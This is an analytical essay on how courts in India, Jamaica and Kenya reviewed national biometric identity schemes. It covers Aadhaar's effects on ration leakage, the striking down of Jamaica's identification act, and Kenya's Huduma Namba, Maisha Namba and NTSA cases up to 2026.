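The best evidence on whether the checks worked also comes from Jharkhand. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) combines a randomised experiment with a study of later changes in the state's ration system. The state supplies grain to licensed shopkeepers, who sell it to poor households at very low prices. The paper measures leakage as the gap between the grain the government sent out and the grain households received.

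The researchers and the state government randomly chose which of 132 sub-districts, home to about 15 million beneficiaries, would get fingerprint machines first, and used the rest as a comparison group. On average, the machines did not reduce leakage. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for beneficiaries, and households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received 10% less.

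Leakage failed to fall because a shopkeeper could check a customer's fingerprint correctly and still give her less grain than she was due. As long as the state sent each shop its full allocation every month, regardless of what the machines had recorded, he could keep the rest.

In mid-2017 the state began using the records to work out how much grain each shopkeeper should still have in stock, and reduced the next delivery accordingly. Leakage fell sharply, but households also received less, because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain passed part of the shortage on to their customers. The state dropped the policy after a few months. The evidence for this stage is weaker than for the first because it is based on changes over time rather than random assignment.

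Jharkhand was cancelling ration cards in the same period. Officials described the holders as ghosts, but the economists' survey found that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries in Jharkhand lost access at some point during the reforms. The petitioners put the number of failed checks across India at 2.76 million. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the court was looking at a small part of the exclusion.

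Muralidharan and colleagues summarise their results as a trade-off between less corruption and substantial harm to honest people. Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call that summary misleading. They see "pain without gain", because leakage fell only during one brief stage, which the state abandoned. Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their reading. The two sides largely agree about what happened in the shops, but disagree about how much weight to give a successful crackdown that did not last. The critics have the better case for judging section 7, because the section authorises the check at the counter, and that check did not reduce leakage by itself.

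Biometric checks can work. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar also studied biometric smartcards for paying pensioners and workers on the jobs programme in Andhra Pradesh. Payments became faster and less money went missing, with no loss of access. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had not enrolled, whereas in Jharkhand a household without a linked number risked losing benefits.

The first results from Jharkhand came out in 2020, so the majority could not have used them. But the events they describe took place between 2016 and 2018, while the case was pending. The judges could have asked the government for figures on cancelled ration cards, or upheld section 7 for a limited period and required the government to report on exclusion.

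### Whether scale decided the case

Sikri openly relied on the size of the system in two places. The first concerned people who had enrolled before the Act was passed. Section 59 validated their enrolments retrospectively, and he upheld it partly because enrolling them all again would be an unnecessary burden. He allowed anyone who objected to withdraw. But he had already found the Act valid by then, so that burden explains only why he upheld the old enrolments.

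The second was his answer on exclusion, where he wrote that Aadhaar reached "hundreds of millions of deserving persons" and that shelving it would do society more harm than good. Sikri was considering future disruption, which a judge may properly weigh, so this was not the sunk-cost fallacy of continuing with something because of what one has already spent. But the government was responsible for much of that disruption. It had spread Aadhaar through the welfare system while interim orders required it to stay voluntary, and by 2018 it could cite people's dependence on Aadhaar as a reason to uphold it.

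Some critics go further and infer that the judges upheld Aadhaar because it had become too big to stop. The majority did not give this reason in its opinion. Sikri's findings on the aim of the Act, on duplicates and on the small intrusion into privacy would also apply to a system with a thousand members. Privacy International, which opposed Aadhaar, thought the agency's claims about data security were central to the ruling. The majority also struck down the bank and phone links, which affected enormous numbers of people, although cancelling them disrupted very little because accounts and phones worked without them. The ruling is about as consistent with deference to Parliament on welfare and tax as with a wish to avoid disruption.

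Chandrachud would have struck down the Act but kept the billion records for a year, barred all use of them in the meantime, and ordered their destruction unless Parliament passed a new law that met his objections. This would still have been severely disruptive, because every ration shop and pension office using Aadhaar would have had to go back to other documents for that year.

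## Review before deployment: Jamaica's identification act

The Jamaican judges did not have to worry about disruption of that kind, because the government had still not brought the National Identification and Registration Act into force when they heard the case in October 2018. The governor-general had signed it on 8 December 2017, the same day that, by The Gleaner's dates, the Inter-American Development Bank approved its loan. Nobody had enrolled, so Julian Robinson had no evidence that the system had harmed anyone and had to persuade the three judges to rule on the Act's wording alone.

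### Suing over a law that is not in force

Robinson sued under section 19 of Jamaica's constitution, which covers rights "likely to be contravened" as well as those already breached. The attorney general, Marlene Malahoo Forte, replied that the suit was premature and that the court should wait for the promised data protection law and the regulations under the Act. GISWatch's *Artificial intelligence and "consent of the governed"* (2019) notes that the data protection bill had existed in draft since 2017 but Parliament had not yet debated it.

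She cited *August and Gabb v R* (2018), a Caribbean Court of Justice case about a parole board. The court found no fault with the statute's text but left prisoners free to challenge later how the board used its powers.

Chief Justice Sykes thought this case did not help her. A claimant can argue that the words of a law violate a right, or that a law with acceptable words violates rights in practice. Robinson could not make the second argument because it needs evidence of the law in operation, but the first needs only the text. If an Act requires every citizen to give fingerprints or face prosecution, a judge can tell what it will do before it comes into force.

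Sykes held that a court must judge the law Parliament has passed, and that upholding it because other laws were on the way would be "a serious dereliction of duty". He found some support in the Aadhaar judgment, where the majority examined the safeguards in the Aadhaar Act itself even though India already had an information technology statute with data protection rules. He also quoted Justice Chandrachud's warning about developing countries that adopt biometric systems and write the protective laws as an afterthought.

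### The objection that the claim was politics

The attorney general also asked the court to dismiss parts of the claim as "naked politics dressed up in the form of a right". She took the phrase from a 1971 judgment in a case where workers had sued a mining company, Alcoa Minerals, for refusing to recognise the union they wanted. Sykes observed that neither she nor the judge in that case had defined naked politics. He said section 19 is open to anyone, whatever their political opinions. Judges can decide whether a law breaches a right, but they have no legal test for whether a claim is too political to hear.

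The attorney general's remark had some basis. Robinson was general secretary of the People's National Party, which had been absent when Parliament passed the Act, and less than six months later he was challenging it in court. But his motives had no bearing on whether compulsory enrolment was lawful, and he would have had to enrol like everyone else. He also told the court that the idea of a national identification system had begun under his own party, when Michael Manley led it. In his written case, he said he was challenging particular provisions, not the whole Act.

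### What the court found in the Act

Sykes, whose opinion takes up most of the judgment, began with compulsion. He adopted the Indian judges' division of privacy into control over one's body, information and choices. The attorney general argued that the Charter's right to liberty protects people only from physical detention, and that taking fingerprints under threat of prosecution does not interfere with the body because it involves no assault.

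Sykes preferred the Canadian approach. In *R v Dyment* (1988), a doctor took a blood sample from an injured driver for medical reasons and then gave it to the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the police had acted unlawfully in receiving it. On this view, the driver was wronged because he lost control over information from his own body, even though nobody had used force. Sykes held that compulsory fingerprinting is a search of the person.

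The state therefore had to justify compulsory enrolment. Parliament had softened the penalty for refusing to enrol. A conviction would not form part of a person's criminal record, and a court could not jail someone merely for failing to pay the fine. But the offence continued for as long as the person remained unenrolled, so the state could prosecute the same person repeatedly. Parents had to enrol their children, who could not leave the system as adults.

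Sykes saw only one advantage of compulsion over a voluntary scheme, that more people would enrol sooner, and he did not think it was enough. He may have undervalued compulsion, because a person who wants two identities is unlikely to volunteer for a system that would expose them. But this supports checking the identity of people who claim particular benefits, and does little to justify prosecuting people who claim no benefits.

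The attorney general also argued that Jamaicans had already given the state most of this information, and that the Act would merely consolidate the numbers they had for births, tax, passports, voting and national insurance. Sykes answered that most of the existing schemes were voluntary, that parents did not have to supply biometric data to register a birth, and that no single number had ever linked the records.

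The act covered an unusually wide range of data. The authority had to record a person's height, marital history and parents' names where available, along with existing reference numbers for tax, driving, health and welfare. If it could not scan someone's eyes or veins, it could take two of the following: footprints, toe prints and palm prints. Sykes at first thought this list was constitutional, but changed his mind because the state had not shown that it needed so much data.

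Sykes also objected to outsiders' access to the data. Section 39 allowed a "requesting entity", which could be a public body, a company or an individual, to ask the authority to verify someone's identity. The authority could not disclose fingerprints or other core biometric data in reply. But the section required the requesting entity to use information obtained through "its access to the Database" only for verification. Sykes took "its" to mean the requesting entity's, and concluded that outsiders would have access to the database itself. The attorney general did not explain why they needed this access.

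This is a fair reading of the grammar, but "access" could also mean sending a query and receiving an answer. Sykes himself had cited Aharon Barak's view that judges should prefer a reasonable interpretation that keeps a law valid. Other wording in the act made such an interpretation harder to adopt. The act required the requesting entity to tell people about the "uses", in the plural, that it might make of their information, and did not require it to delete anything afterwards.

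A requesting entity that misused the data faced a maximum fine of J$500,000, then about US$4,000. Robinson's lawyer, Michael Hylton, argued that a company might pay this as a business expense. Sykes agreed, and added that such misuse is hard to detect because copying data leaves the original in place. If the authorities caught one misuse in 20, the expected fine for each would be J$25,000, and a company could profit from any misuse that earned it more than that. By contrast, someone who broke into the database could go to prison for 25 years.

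The Act did not provide for anyone outside the authority to check whether it was misusing the data. The authority's own board was to supervise the administration and write policies on data security. The majority in the Indian case had considered the oversight of Aadhaar sufficient, but Sykes preferred Chandrachud's view that such a system needs an independent monitor with the power to enforce the rules.

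Hylton also found a gap in the protection of DNA. The Act's definition of biometric information left out DNA, but the Act also amended another law so that the authority could obtain DNA records to verify someone's identity. It did not require the authority to destroy those records afterwards. The Act's limits on disclosure covered only "identity information", a term that depended on the definition of biometric information. The authority might therefore need a judge's permission to disclose a fingerprint but not a DNA profile. Sykes considered this probable.

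On equality, the attorney general argued that the Act treated all Jamaicans alike. Sykes held that the right comparison was with visitors, who did not have to show the number. The attorney general said that Parliament could not impose the same requirements on foreigners, but Sykes knew of no legal obstacle to doing so.

He found that both compulsory enrolment and the duty to show the number discriminated against Jamaicans. The finding on enrolment is less convincing, because most population registers leave out tourists, who have little reason to be in them, and because the disadvantage Robinson complained of arose when people had to show the number to get a service.

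Some of Robinson's challenges failed. Sykes upheld the section that set up the database, because any identification system needs one. He also upheld the section on what the card would display, because the government had not yet written the regulations that would settle it. On that point he in effect accepted the attorney general's argument about timing, although he did not put it that way.

### The evidence the state did not bring

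Under the principle of data minimisation, a state should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires. Sykes asked how little information would be enough to give Jamaicans a safe and reliable means of identification. He held that the answer had to come from evidence, not from a lawyer's submissions. The government's only witness did not address the question.

The government could have tried to answer it. Sykes himself explained that biometric matching is probabilistic and that additional data can reduce errors. Suppose Jamaica has 2.8 million people to register, which makes about 3.9 trillion possible pairs. If fingerprints wrongly matched one pair in a billion, the system would produce about 3,900 false matches, and the government could argue that it needed iris scans to resolve them. If the error rate were one in a trillion, there would be about four false matches, which a clerk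 could resolve with a few phone calls. An expert could have told the court which error rate was closer to the truth. A similar argument for recording blood type is much harder to imagine, because many people share the same type.

The rest of the government's case had the same weakness. Its witness said banks needed to know their customers better to meet international money-laundering rules. Sykes replied that regulators had required Jamaican banks to identify their customers for over 20 years, and that he had seen no evidence that they could not do so. A government policy paper mentioned people using dead people's birth certificates and passports, but did not say how many. Sykes asked whether the state was using "a nuclear weapon to kill a mosquito".

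The government may have had little time to prepare such evidence before Parliament passed the Act. An editorial in The Gleaner, quoted by GISWatch, linked the haste partly to the development bank's timetable for the loan. But the government's witness could have used the several months between the filing of the claim and the hearing to prepare it.

The missing evidence was decisive on whether the state could collect so much information from everyone. With better evidence, the court might have upheld the list of data to be collected, and perhaps compulsory enrolment. Evidence mattered much less to whether the information would be safe, because the low maximum fine, the lack of an auditor and the gap over DNA were faults in the act's text. Sykes wrote that even a voluntary scheme would have been unconstitutional with such weak protection for the stored data.

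### The comparison with Aadhaar

The attorney general could point out that India's highest court had recently upheld most of a larger biometric system. In response, Sykes listed 14 differences between the two systems, some of them overlapping. The table gives the main ones, and its last column separates features of the Indian scheme from protections that the Indian court added or required.

| Issue | Aadhaar, as the Indian majority described or limited it | Jamaica's Act, as Sykes read it | Source of the Indian position |
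|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The minimum needed | No evidence that it was the minimum | Finding based on evidence |
| Purpose of each check | Not recorded | Statistics on people's social and economic activity would require such records | Scheme |
| Links between databases | Information kept separate | One number connecting government databases | Scheme |
| Outsiders' access | None to the database | Access for verification | Scheme |
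| Storage after a check | Requesting bodies could not keep biometrics | No ban on keeping data received | Scheme |
| Oversight | Two institutions | No independent audit | Scheme |
| Refusal to enrol | No criminal penalty | Criminal offence | Scheme |
| Disclosure of a person's data | Person has a chance to be heard first | No right to be heard | Court |
| Failed biometric check | Other identification accepted | No alternative | Court |
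| Children | Parental consent, with a right to leave | Compulsory, with no right to leave | Court |
| Private companies | No use based on a contract alone | Could demand the number for goods and services | Court |

The comparison is less even than it looks, because Sykes compared Jamaica's Act as Parliament had written it with India's Act after judges had corrected it. The original Aadhaar Act would have done worse on the last four rows. He also described Aadhaar as voluntary, although the Supreme Court of Jamaica elsewhere acknowledged that Indian officials had come to treat it as mandatory.

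Sykes preferred Chandrachud's dissent on privacy and oversight, yet for this comparison he relied on majority findings that Chandrachud had disputed, such as how little the system revealed about people's lives. His argument still works if he meant that Jamaica's Act would fail even by the majority's more lenient standards. The Indian majority had required data minimisation, limits on storage and safeguards against misuse, and it upheld Aadhaar because it accepted evidence that the system provided them. Jamaica's government could not rely on the Indian ruling without offering comparable evidence.

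### Why the whole Act fell

Robinson had challenged only some of the Act's provisions, and Sykes had upheld a few of those, but the three judges unanimously declared the entire Act "null, void and of no effect". GISWatch reports that they felt obliged to do so because so many of its clauses were unconstitutional. The chief justice himself explained that what remained could not stand.

The section that made enrolment compulsory also contained the procedure for enrolling. Without that section and the list of data to be collected, Jamaica would have had an authority with a database, but no lawful rules on whom to put in it or what to record about them. The authority could issue a number only after entering someone's information, and a card only after enrolling them, so the sections on numbers and cards could not have been applied. In India, by contrast, the court could remove private companies'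 use of Aadhaar and leave the welfare system working.

Commonwealth courts often apply a test from a 1947 Privy Council decision on an Alberta statute. They ask whether the valid parts can survive on their own, and whether the legislature would have passed them without the rest. The Jamaican government's witness had told the court that serious problems would continue and get worse unless the Act took effect "in its current form". That evidence made it hard for the government to argue that Parliament would have passed a voluntary version instead of the compulsory one.

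Rewriting the Act would have required the judges to do Parliament's work. Changing "shall" to "may" in the duty to enrol would have dealt with compulsion, but the Act also lacked an auditor, a duty to delete data and an alternative for people whose fingerprints did not match. To supply these, the court would have had to choose the auditor's powers and set new penalties. The Indian judges did add some protections of their own, but they were preserving a system already in use. Jamaica's system had not been deployed, so Parliament could start again without taking anything away from anyone.

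### The case against early review

A court that rules before a system starts has to predict how officials will use it, and may strike down a law because of abuses that would never have happened. Sykes's warning about profiling is open to this criticism. He feared that algorithms could infer facts people had never disclosed, and he thought governments tend to use any power that nobody restrains.

But the Charter requires a violation to be likely, and a law may permit a violation that is unlikely to happen. Sykes made this requirement easier to meet by asking claimants for proof only at the lower end of the balance of probabilities. Even so, a general lesson from history is weak evidence of what one Jamaican agency would do. GISWatch goes further than Sykes and calls the scheme Jamaica's first attempt to use AI extensively to collect and analyse public data. The provisions Sykes examined describe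 a register, identity checks and statistics, but not a system for scoring people.

The ruling did not depend on these predictions. Under the Act's text, everyone it covered would have had to give up biometric data or risk prosecution, and no official had general discretion to make enrolment voluntary. The low fine and the lack of an auditor were also clear from the text.

If the judges had told Robinson to come back later, the authority could have collected millions of fingerprints before they ruled. India's experience suggests that interim orders might not have prevented this. A person can replace a stolen card but not a fingerprint, and a court cannot recall data that someone has already copied. Delay did the Jamaican government little harm. The government called the scheme urgent, but more than a year after the governor-general signed the Act, it had set no date for bringing it into force,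 and Sykes remarked that society was still functioning.

Early review misses problems that appear only in use. Sykes could see from the text that the Act made no provision for failed matches, but not how often matches would fail or how clerks would treat the people affected. In Jharkhand, much of the harm came from cancelled ration cards and dishonest shopkeepers, which no one could have found by reading the Aadhaar Act. If Jamaica's Act had survived, Sykes's distinction between text and practice would have allowed someone to bring another case once the system was running.

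The attorney general's best point concerned the unfinished data protection law, which might have provided the independent regulator and heavier penalties that the Act lacked. Sykes was right that a promised law protects nobody, since Parliament can delay it, weaken it or never pass it. But he could have addressed that risk by barring the government from starting the system until adequate protections were in force. Such an order would have been a reasonable answer to the poor safeguards, but it would not have fixed compulsory enrolment or the excessive list of data, because rules on how the state handles fingerprints do not justify collecting them.

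## Conditions instead of a ban: Kenya's Huduma Namba and Maisha Namba

The High Court of Kenya made an order much like that in January 2020, nine months after the Jamaican ruling. The government could keep its new population register but could not use the data until it had put proper rules in place. The court blocked the register's identity card in October 2021, but it did not hold in either ruling that Kenya could not have a biometric identity system.

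### The amendment and the interim order

The government created the register through an omnibus bill, which makes unconnected changes to many laws at once. The National Assembly passed it in November 2018. The bill added section 9A to the registration law. Under that section, the register would take in information from other agencies' databases, give everyone a number and support the printing of almost every official document, from birth certificates to driving licences. The new definition of biometric data covered earlobe shape and voice as well as fingerprints and DNA.

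The Nubian Rights Forum, the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights sued in February 2019. They argued that omnibus bills were meant for minor corrections, that the public had too little chance to comment, and that the Senate, which represents Kenya's counties, should have voted on the bill. They also objected that Kenya had no data protection law.

The petitioners had already asked for an interim order to halt the scheme when officials began a 30-day enrolment drive on 15 March. Kenyan judges grant such an order if the applicant has an arguable case and would suffer harm by waiting. They also consider the public interest and whether the case would become pointless without an order. They need "strong and cogent reasons" to suspend part of a statute.

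The government replied that a halt would waste public money and expose it to claims from its contractors. It said a pilot had harmed nobody and that existing laws protected the data. The High Court of Kenya noted that one of those laws, a 2018 act on computer misuse, was under suspension by court order.

On 1 April 2019 the judges suspended the DNA and GPS provisions but let enrolment continue. Until they decided the case, officials could not make enrolment compulsory, set a deadline for it, require it for public services or share the data with any other agency or person.

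These terms resemble the Indian interim orders and are just as hard to enforce when officials deal with the public. But the Kenyan judges imposed them about two weeks into mass enrolment, whereas India's Supreme Court waited three years. The government had already promised the court not to collect DNA or GPS data, so the suspension required no further concession, but it turned that promise into a duty the court could enforce.

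One drawback of the order was that officials went on collecting fingerprints and other personal data from people across the country without a data protection law. The government later said they had finished the mass collection before the Data Protection Act took effect on 25 November 2019.

### The conditions set in January 2020

Kenya's Parliament passed the Data Protection Act after the hearing but before the ruling, and the judges called the parties back to comment on it. Unlike Jamaica's promised data protection law, the Act came in time to help the government, but there were no regulations under it and no commissioner in office.

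The High Court of Kenya rejected all three objections to the way Parliament had passed the amendment. It found that the public had known about the bill since April 2018 and could comment until the committee hearings in June. It also held that an omnibus bill is acceptable if people can still take part, and that a national population register is not a county matter, so the Senate did not need to vote.

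The judges singled out DNA and GPS coordinates as "intrusive and unnecessary" for identifying people. According to Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems*, one reason was that the government had no practical means of processing either for the whole population. Data that nobody can process cannot help to identify anyone, so collecting them fails the test of rational connection. But the judges struck down the two provisions on DNA and GPS data only to the extent that no specific law authorised and regulated the collection. Parliament could still pass such a law, although it would have to overcome the finding that the data were unnecessary.

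The judges found fingerprints and the other biometrics necessary for identification, despite expert evidence about their limits. Anand Venkatanarayanan, a computer security specialist who had also given evidence against Aadhaar, explained that two readings of the same finger never match perfectly, so the operator of a system has to choose how close a match must be. If the operator requires a 99% match, someone whose prints have changed with age can enrol twice. If the operator accepts a much looser one, the system will mistake some new applicants for people already on the register and refuse to enrol them. He said this problem could not be fixed because it was inherent in biometrics.

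The court was much less satisfied with the safeguards. The register covered children, but no rules dealt with their data or what would happen to it when they grew up. The government described its encryption and its limits on staff access, but no regulations required either, and it gave no good reason for the lack of regulations. Privacy International notes that the judges thought the scheme appeared to have been rushed.

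The High Court judges therefore allowed the government to proceed "only on condition that" it first enacted an "appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system* (Cullen, 2020) describes this as a halt, which it was until the rules existed.

However, the condition was vague. The judgment identified gaps but did not set out what adequate rules would contain, and the final orders set no deadline or duty to report back. If the government decided it had done enough, someone would have to sue again to prove otherwise. Some of the groups in the case appealed. According to Open Society Justice Initiative's *New Kenya High Court Judgment Sets Important Precedent for Digital ID Privacy* (2021), they wanted the courts to spell out the framework and give the people affected a part in designing it.

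### The card and the missing assessment

In October 2020 the government published two sets of regulations, one for the register and one on data protection in civil registration. Kenya's first Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office on 16 November. Two days later the interior minister announced the Huduma Card. The Katiba Institute and Yash Pal Ghai filed their challenge within a week.

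They relied mainly on section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which requires whoever is responsible for data processing to carry out an impact assessment before it starts if it is "likely to result in high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The table lists the four things an assessment must contain, with examples of the questions each would raise about the card.

| Required content | Questions about the Huduma Card |
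|---|---|
| Description of the processing and its purposes | Which agencies will read the card, and for which services? |
| Necessity and proportionality | Does a clinic need a biometric check, or would an existing card do? |
| Risks to people's rights | How many people have no birth certificate or no readable fingerprints? |
| Safeguards and other measures | What can a person turned away at the counter do that day? |

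The Data Commissioner, who was responsible for enforcing the Act, sided with the government and argued that Ghai should have complained to her office before going to court. The applicants replied that she had been in the job for about a week when they sued, and that she had produced no evidence that she yet had a desk or an address.

Justice Jairus Ngaah agreed with her about Ghai, who could have asked the court to exempt him from the complaints procedure but had not. The Katiba Institute was not on the register and so had no right to complain to the commissioner, and Ngaah let it sue in the public interest. Oddly, this meant an organisation with no data in the system could bring the case when a man whose data the government held could not. Without an active pressure group, the court might not have ruled on section 31 for a long time.

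### Why the Act reached data collected before it

The government's main defence was that officials had finished collecting the data before section 31 became law. Courts normally presume that a statute does not impose new duties on past conduct, since nobody can comply with a rule that does not yet exist.

Ngaah answered that the duty was not new. Kenya's 2010 constitution already protected privacy, and Parliament had passed the Data Protection Act to give effect to that right. The state had chosen to collect the data before creating the legal protection, so it had to accept being judged by the later Act. He drew on English cases that treat retrospectivity as a matter of fairness, and sided "with the individual or the citizen against the might of the state". He also held that the government could not reopen the question, because the 2020 judgment had already applied the Act to data in the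 register.

The last point is the strongest. The constitutional argument is incomplete, because a duty to respect privacy does not obviously include a duty to write a document with four specific parts. Afronomicslaw (2022) goes further and argues that states may have a human rights duty to assess high-risk processing, which would make the assessment part of the right to privacy whether or not a statute required one.

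Ngaah could have reached the same result without applying the Act retrospectively. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the Act defines processing to include storing, retrieving and using data as well as collecting them. To issue a card in December 2020, officials had to retrieve and use a person's record, and by then the Act had been in force for a year. Section 31 could therefore have applied to that new processing.

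If only the card breached the Act, the remedy is to stop it until the government has done an assessment, but if the original collection was also unlawful, a judge might order the state to delete the data. Ngaah found that the collection was unlawful too, but he did not order deletion. He quashed the decision to roll out the card and required an assessment before any further processing or rollout. By contrast, the High Court ordered the deletion of iris and face data that the Worldcoin Foundation had collected without a proper assessment, according to allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data*.

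The judge refused a separate order prohibiting the rollout, partly because it was unclear, eleven months after the minister's announcement, whether the rollout was still going on or had finished.

The whole scheme's legal basis was also in doubt. Another three-judge High Court bench, with Ngaah presiding, had declared the 2018 omnibus Act and other laws void because the National Assembly had passed them without the Senate. That decision conflicted with the January 2020 ruling that the register did not concern the Senate. The government had appealed, and Ngaah did not know the appeal's status. He said he shuddered to think that the entire litigation might have no legal consequence.

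### What an assessment can and cannot reveal

The government carried out the assessment. It also asked the Court of Appeal to suspend Ngaah's orders, and lost. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reports that the judges thought the state had applied too late and was already complying, so there was nothing to suspend. But when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about the ruling, the ministry had still not published the assessment, so the public could not see what risks officials had found.

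A good assessment can expose problems while they are still easy to fix. Privacy International argues that it should come before any other decision about an identity system, including whether to use biometrics, whether to encrypt the database and what documents people must bring to enrol. On that view, some proposals should be dropped at the concept stage. If officials had been required to count the Kenyans without birth certificates before designing the enrolment form, they might have designed it differently.

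By late 2020 the government had already made those decisions. It had collected the data and, according to an estimate some lawmakers later cited, had allegedly spent ten billion shillings (over US$69 million) on the project. An assessment at that stage could still lead to better access controls or a fallback for failed fingerprint checks, but assessors were unlikely to conclude that Kenya should not have built the register.

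Like early court review, an assessment misses problems that appear only in use. An agency can test its scanners on a sample of manual workers to estimate how often they will fail, but it can't easily predict which clerks will ignore the fallback procedure or what a future minister will want to do with the data.

The larger weakness is that the agency assesses itself. Ngaah ordered the government to do an assessment in accordance with section 31, so it had to have some content, but he did not review the finished assessment or order its publication. If the ministry had written that the risk of exclusion was low because few people lacked documents, a critic would have needed to see the assessment, find better figures and start another case.

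The rules also left it unclear when an agency had to do an assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Ngaah never explained what made the Huduma Card "high risk". The commissioner tried to list high-risk activities in general regulations, which Parliament had not yet approved, but these exempted civil registration bodies. The separate regulations for those bodies only referred back to section 31. So the agencies running the national identity register had less guidance than an ordinary company would have.

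In a joint statement four days after the judgment, Kenyan civil society groups applauded the requirement for an assessment but asked for further reforms (ARTICLE 19, 2021).

### The same omission in Maisha Namba

William Ruto's government, which took office in 2022, abandoned Huduma Namba and proposed Maisha Namba instead. The new scheme had a chip card, a digital identity, a lifelong personal number and a master population register.

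In December 2023 the High Court halted Maisha Namba for lack of a data protection impact assessment, two years after quashing the Huduma Card for the same reason. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports that the challengers again included the Katiba Institute and the Nubian Rights Forum. They argued that the scheme had no legal basis and that officials had collected all its data illegally. The court reportedly also found that the government had not adequately consulted or informed the public.

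The court later lifted that order, halted the scheme again in mid-2024, and then lifted the second order. By October 2026 no court order was blocking Maisha Namba and no final judgment had stopped it. The government was preparing to connect it to birth registration.

The 2021 ruling should have made the 2023 case unnecessary. Officials knew that the High Court treated section 31 as binding on a national identity scheme, and the assessment it requires costs very little compared with a new population register. They still launched without a compliant assessment, which suggests they expected a court to do no worse than delay them. They may instead have been careless, since a new government had taken over and the regulations were confusing.

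An interim order against an identity card also becomes harder to maintain as the new card replaces the old one. If the state has stopped producing the old card, halting the new one leaves an 18-year-old with no card. An order meant to protect people's rights then makes it harder for them to vote, open a bank account or apply for work. The state can avoid this by keeping the old card available until the case ends, and a judge can order it to do so.

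### Logbooks and licences in 2026

A judge did something very similar in a case about vehicle records. On 10 June 2026, Kenya's National Transport and Safety Authority began replacing paper logbooks, which show who owns a vehicle, with electronic ones. Two men, Javan Onyango and Emmanuel Kiplagat, asked the High Court to suspend the programme. Onyango said he did not oppose digital services, only the way the authority had introduced this one.

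The petitioners' strongest evidence was the authority's timetable. Kipkemoi (2026), in *Bid to halt NTSA e-logbook rollout lands in court*, reports that registration for the consultation closed on 20 May, information sessions ran from 2 to 4 June, and the programme started six days later. The petitioners argued that the authority had fixed the start date before hearing from anyone, so it was informing the public rather than consulting it. They also asked for the authority's impact assessments and security audits.

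On 24 July Justice Patricia Nyaundi Mande declined to treat the application as urgent and noted that the authority had already begun issuing the documents. She gave the authority until 29 July to respond and listed the case for the following day. The petitioners had warned that if the rollout continued, a ruling might have no practical effect by the time the court heard their case.

In August she made a limited interim order that bars the authority from permanently discontinuing or invalidating existing paper logbooks before judgment but lets the electronic system continue. She observed that the electronic register had existed since 2014 and that nobody was challenging it. The authority had told her that paper logbooks remained valid anyway, according to allAfrica's *High Court Orders NTSA to Keep Recognising Physical Logbooks Amid e-Logbook Case* (2026). As with DNA in 2019, the judge mostly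 held the state to what it had already said it would do.

Paper logbooks make the switch to electronic ones easier to reverse. If the petitioners win, owners with paper documents can carry on using them, and the authority cannot argue that everyone now depends on the electronic version. The order does not address personal data that the authority processes before the case is decided.

The court had been tougher on the same authority in June, when it temporarily suspended smart driving licences and automated traffic fines (Gitonga, *Court suspends NTSA smart driving licence, automated fines system*). In *Court Freezes NTSA Automated Traffic Fines System After Petition Questions Legality*, Kamau (2026) describes a 21-year deal with a printing company and a bank, a planned licence fee of 3,050 shillings and a network of 1,000 traffic cameras.

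The judges probably stopped the licences partly because that scheme came to court earlier, as Nyaundi's remark about issuance suggests. But even if both schemes had been at the same stage, a judge could reasonably have treated them differently, because a driver cannot opt out of a fine, while a vehicle owner can keep a paper logbook, and a 21-year contract is hard to undo.

### Discipline or delay

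Procedural review, in which a court checks whether the state followed the required steps, has advantages for the court. Ngaah had to decide only whether section 31 applied and whether the government had done an assessment, not whether Kenya needed a new identity card or how much fraud would justify one. The Katiba Institute did not have to prove that the card had harmed anyone. Jamaica's judges needed a long constitutional judgment to reach their result, and much of it depended on values that people disagree about.

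A procedural ruling is also easier for a government to accept, because the government can comply and continue with the project. Lawyers can also reuse the argument. Once the High Court had applied section 31 to Huduma Namba, they could invoke it against Maisha Namba without first establishing a new right.

Critics can point out that Kenya now has a biometric population register with a lifelong number for each person, which is roughly what the government wanted in 2018. The government lost the ability to collect DNA and GPS data, but it had promised not to collect them anyway. The ministry wrote one assessment, which it did not promptly publish, and the successor scheme, Maisha Namba, had no proper assessment when it was challenged in court.

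Huduma Namba was eventually dropped, but the ruling was probably not the main reason. It left the government free to resume the scheme once it had done the assessment, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected the government to do so. The scheme ended after a change of government, at least partly because the previous government had failed to engage with the public, as Biometric Update reports. The delay may have helped by leaving the card unfinished when Ruto took over, since a card that most adults already carried would have been harder to drop.

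On this evidence, procedural review mainly achieved delay, and the value of that delay depended on what others did with the time. Review could achieve more if judges required more of the government. The 2021 order could have required the government to publish the assessment, let the Katiba Institute respond and return to court before issuing cards. Someone outside the ministry could then have checked whether it had taken the assessment seriously, without Ngaah having to choose Kenya's identity policy.

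### Nubian and Somali Kenyans

Even a well-supervised assessment would have done little to address one of the original complaints. Kenya's Nubians descend from Sudanese soldiers in the British colonial army. Like Somali Kenyans and some other minorities, many have to go through vetting, in which officials demand extra proof of citizenship before issuing an identity card. Registration law lets officials ask for this evidence. In 2019 the government acknowledged that it vetted Nubians and members of border communities, but denied that this was discrimination.

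The Nubian Rights Forum argued that the new register would make the problem worse. Enrolment required existing documents, so people denied an identity card could not easily get a Huduma Namba. The government had linked the number to health care, farm subsidies, cash payments and housing, so people without one might lose access to all of these.

Two African human rights bodies had already ruled against Kenya over its treatment of Nubians, in 2011 and 2015. But the High Court held in 2020 that the amendment did not itself distinguish between Nubians and anyone else. If the older registration laws were unfair, people had to challenge them separately, as the University of Melbourne explains. The judges also found too little evidence of discrimination in this case. They accepted that people without documents or with poor fingerprints might be excluded, and said the new rules must address that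 risk, but did not consider it enough to make the register unconstitutional.

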